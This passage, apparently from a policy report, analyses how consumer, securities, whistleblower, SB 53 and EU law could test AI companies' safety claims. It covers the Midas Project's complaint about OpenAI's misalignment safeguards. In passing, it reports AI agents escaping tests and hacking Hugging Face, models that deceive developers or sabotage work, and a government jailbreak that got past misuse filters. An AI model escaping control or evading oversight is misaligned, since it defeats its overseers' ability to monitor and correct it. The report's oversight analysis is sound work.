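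Many of the claims against OpenAI would fail the test of materiality. Someone paying for ChatGPT might care whether OpenAI had tested it for dangerous behaviour, but few customers would have cancelled on learning that the Superalignment team was short of computing power. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable buyer relies on, and OpenAI's line about providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" may be an example. Altman's Senate testimony is hard to challenge under consumer law because he was addressing legislators, not selling a product. Lying to Congress is a crime, but a prosecutor would have to prove that he knew a statement was false.

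Customers cannot sue under the federal ban, but states have similar laws, and Florida used its own to sue OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused them of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and "suppressing internal safety warnings". The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. If Florida can produce those warnings and show what OpenAI told customers at the time, it will have better evidence of a gap between public statements and internal practice than most former employees could offer.

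### Deceiving investors

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. An investor who sues under it must show that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something a reasonable investor would consider important;
- it knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it;
- the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling;
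- the deception caused a loss.

The SEC can bring a case without proving reliance or loss. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that, under the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, a company is liable to investors for an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading. OpenAI's silence about the 2023 break-in would therefore matter only if it had told investors something about its security that the break-in undermined.

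The law is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, the document a company files before the offering. They must trace their shares to that offering, but they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Usually, they do not have to have read the document either. The company can reduce or avoid damages by showing that something else caused the fall in the share price.

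Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, so a mistaken sentence about safety in its registration statement could cost it far more than the same sentence in a blog post. Companies going public usually list their risks at length, but the list itself can mislead investors, who may have a claim if a company warns that its monitoring "could" fail when it knows the monitoring already has. METR's view that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested could matter here, depending on what Anthropic told investors about that monitoring in the filing.

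Opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact. The Supreme Court decided in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about the basis for the opinion. The statement "We believe our safeguards are adequate" might therefore be unlawful if the company had never tested them. A listed company's promises about the future get some legal protection if they come with suitable warnings, but not in an initial public offering.

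Securities law protects investors, though, not everyone a dangerous model might hurt. If the share price never falls, shareholders will struggle to show a loss, no matter how misleading the statement was.

### Impeding reports to the SEC

The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording can violate the rule without proof that the company enforced it or that any employee stayed silent. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements alleged a similar term.

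Enforcing this rule can establish whether a company unlawfully discouraged reports, but not whether the reports would have been true. The rule covers only reports about securities law. Toner told senators in 2024 that many worrying practices at AI companies were not illegal, so an employee would have to "take a guess" at whether the SEC's protections applied (Whistleblower Network News' *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*, 2024).

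### State and European laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They can choose the rules in their framework and change them, but must publish any significant change, with reasons, within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

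Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy might have broken no law. Under SB 53, the attorney general can now act against such a company without showing that it misled a customer or an investor. But the law's strength depends on the framework each company chooses to write. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation practices. If they are right, OpenAI could do very little and still comply with its framework.

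The protection for whistleblowers is narrow. It covers reports that a company has violated SB 53 and reports of catastrophic danger, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage is at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who worked on pretraining, as Coxon did, might not qualify.

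SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face either, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the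 Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its framework without waiting for an employee to complain.

The European Commission can already investigate companies itself. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since the 2nd of that month, the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the Commission has no authority over such tests because the law exempts research.

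### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and Altman said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work.

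The dispute is about one row of a table in the April 2025 framework. In the safeguards column for the High level, OpenAI listed "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and added "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. In the neighbouring risk column, it wrote that a model able to get around the company's technical controls could, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", make every other risk harder to track. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

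In the safety report it published with *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording about autonomy was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify the wording in future versions.

The framework gives this reading some support. The safeguards are meant to address the risk in the neighbouring column, which involves autonomy. A second table requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. That requirement would be partly redundant if a High cyber rating alone were enough. OpenAI also titled the disputed column "safeguard guidelines", although its entries begin with "Require".

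Still, the Midas Project's reading is more natural. People who write rules normally put a condition next to the requirement it limits, and OpenAI did so with "for large-scale internal deployment". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is more useful evidence because it predates the dispute. In April 2025, ten months before the release, it listed misalignment safeguards among the things that a High cyber rating would trigger, but added "probably". So an attentive reader with no stake in this case understood the requirement much as the Midas Project did, though with some doubt.

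Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that it had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations" and that internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

The other results in the report are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of the simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one test by Irregular, an outside security company. The results leave real doubt about whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's framework did not specify what the company should do when there was such doubt.

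The factual half of the complaint, that the safeguards were missing, is less in doubt. OpenAI came close to admitting it when it wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. Whether OpenAI broke its own rule remains disputed, but a court could probably settle that using the rule's text, the drafters' emails from early 2025 and the test results.

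The court would also have to decide which document SB 53 made binding. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate policy for complying with the new laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its official framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). That policy did not exist in February, so if the Preparedness Framework was not binding then, OpenAI would have to identify another published document that was.

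The new policy would make the same complaint harder to bring. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, but breaking it no longer clearly violates SB 53. The official framework applies "in some cases" to models used only inside the company, and OpenAI describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as "exploratory".

In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, returned to the subject. He argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy because they had operated without human direction for days, and asked, "So where are the safeguards now?" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own red lines*). This is a fair question about the later models, but their behavior does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

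By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. It said OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, but had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Anyone can confirm from OpenAI's safety reports that the tiers are missing. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to assign them, because it wrote in the new framework that it would use tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and set out none for harmful manipulation, one of the four categories. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53.

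### What California has done

In February the California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating the first complaint, and it does not seem to have brought a case over GPT-5.3-Codex since. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

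Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites California's unfair competition law and public nuisance law in its caption. Both are much older than SB 53. Under the unfair competition law, the state can win by showing that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It can also rely on breaches of other laws, which could include SB 53. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the community, and the state can prove one without showing that any statement was false.

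The state's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight", yet ignored or missed signs, for weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. Critics of the Hugging Face episode need a public statement like this to show that OpenAI's practice didn't match its claims, because it would cover unreleased models, unlike Altman's Senate testimony. The allegation is untested, but OpenAI's monitoring records should show what its staff could have noticed and when.

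### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before the Senate since May 2025. In June 2026 Senator Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, hoping to move faster because Congress almost always passes that bill. The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still working on the bill on 3 December, and the protections had not become law.

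The act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Employees would only need to reasonably believe what they report. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold much broader than California's, and note that the amendment would also cover contractors. Under the act, an employee who had warned a federal agency that OpenAI's test environment was unsafe would have had a good claim to protection. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current law would protect such an employee.

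Several broader proposals followed Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited him with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that posed a catastrophic risk. This probably overstates his role, because senators were already negotiating a detailed draft within a week of his posts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

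Overriding the state laws could make broken promises harder to punish, since SB 53 is the only US law in force that requires companies to follow their safety frameworks. A federal bill could replace it with a stronger or weaker rule. OpenAI proposed in June that Congress write California's, New York's and Illinois's rules into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

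Another Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for some AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning artificial superintelligence and creating a federal agency for advanced AI (PBS News, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). None of these proposals seems to have become law.

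### What outside evaluators can see

A regulator can demand records, but a third-party evaluator normally sees only what a company agrees to show it. The company decides which version of a model to share, for how long and with which internal documents. It can also restrict what the evaluator publishes, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it required METR to get its approval before publishing.

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. Apollo Research tested a near-final version for deception and sabotage, and Irregular tested one for hacking ability. The other two groups were government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute received a version with OpenAI's misuse filter turned on. In about ten hours, its testers wrote a jailbreak that got past the safeguards on 78% of the forbidden requests OpenAI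 had supplied, with up to 200 attempts per request.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing that result. But readers have to rely on its summary of the outside testers' work, and none of the tests it described would have settled the Midas Project's complaint. The testers examined the model and its defences against misuse by customers. To check the safeguards against misalignment, they would have needed to see how OpenAI's staff used the model and what was monitoring it.

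Evaluators who look inside a company can answer such questions, within limits. Anthropic showed METR examples that it withheld from the public, but OpenAI reportedly gave METR and Redwood only a week of data on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI could also end its new arrangement for embedded assessors, and no US law in force requires it to continue. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish harsh findings, even if nobody asks it to soften them.

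SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, but not to use any. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for mandatory, independent audits, writing that voluntary measures "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Illinois will require such audits from 2028, though their usefulness will depend largely on who chooses the auditors and what they are allowed to see. The European Commission can already demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it.

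### Which claims the law could settle

| Route | Who can bring a case | A claim it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | The FTC or a state | OpenAI told customers that ChatGPT was safe while holding serious warnings that it was not |
| Securities fraud | Investors, the SEC or prosecutors | A company knowingly misled investors about its security or testing |
| Liability for a share offering | People who bought the shares | A factual statement about safety in Anthropic's registration statement was wrong |
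| Rule 21F-17 | The SEC | An exit agreement discouraged reports to the SEC |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A company skipped a step in the framework that was binding at the time |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | A company gave the Commission misleading information about a model |

Many of the best-known allegations concern events that predate the AI laws. Microsoft's test in India and OpenAI's hurried review of GPT-4o both came before SB 53. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power dates from 2023 and was never part of a framework that the law made binding. An investor could argue that the pledge was misleading, but would have to show that it affected the value of the shares, which seems unlikely.

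Other allegations do not concern public statements. If Altman misled his colleague Murati about the lawyers' advice, OpenAI's board could have dismissed him for it. But consumer law would not apply, and securities law would be relevant only if the company had also misled investors. Cunningham complained that OpenAI preferred favourable economic research, which companies are generally free to do unless they tell customers or investors that they publish everything.

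No court could rule on whether Leike was right that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", because no law specifies how much priority a company must give safety relative to its products.
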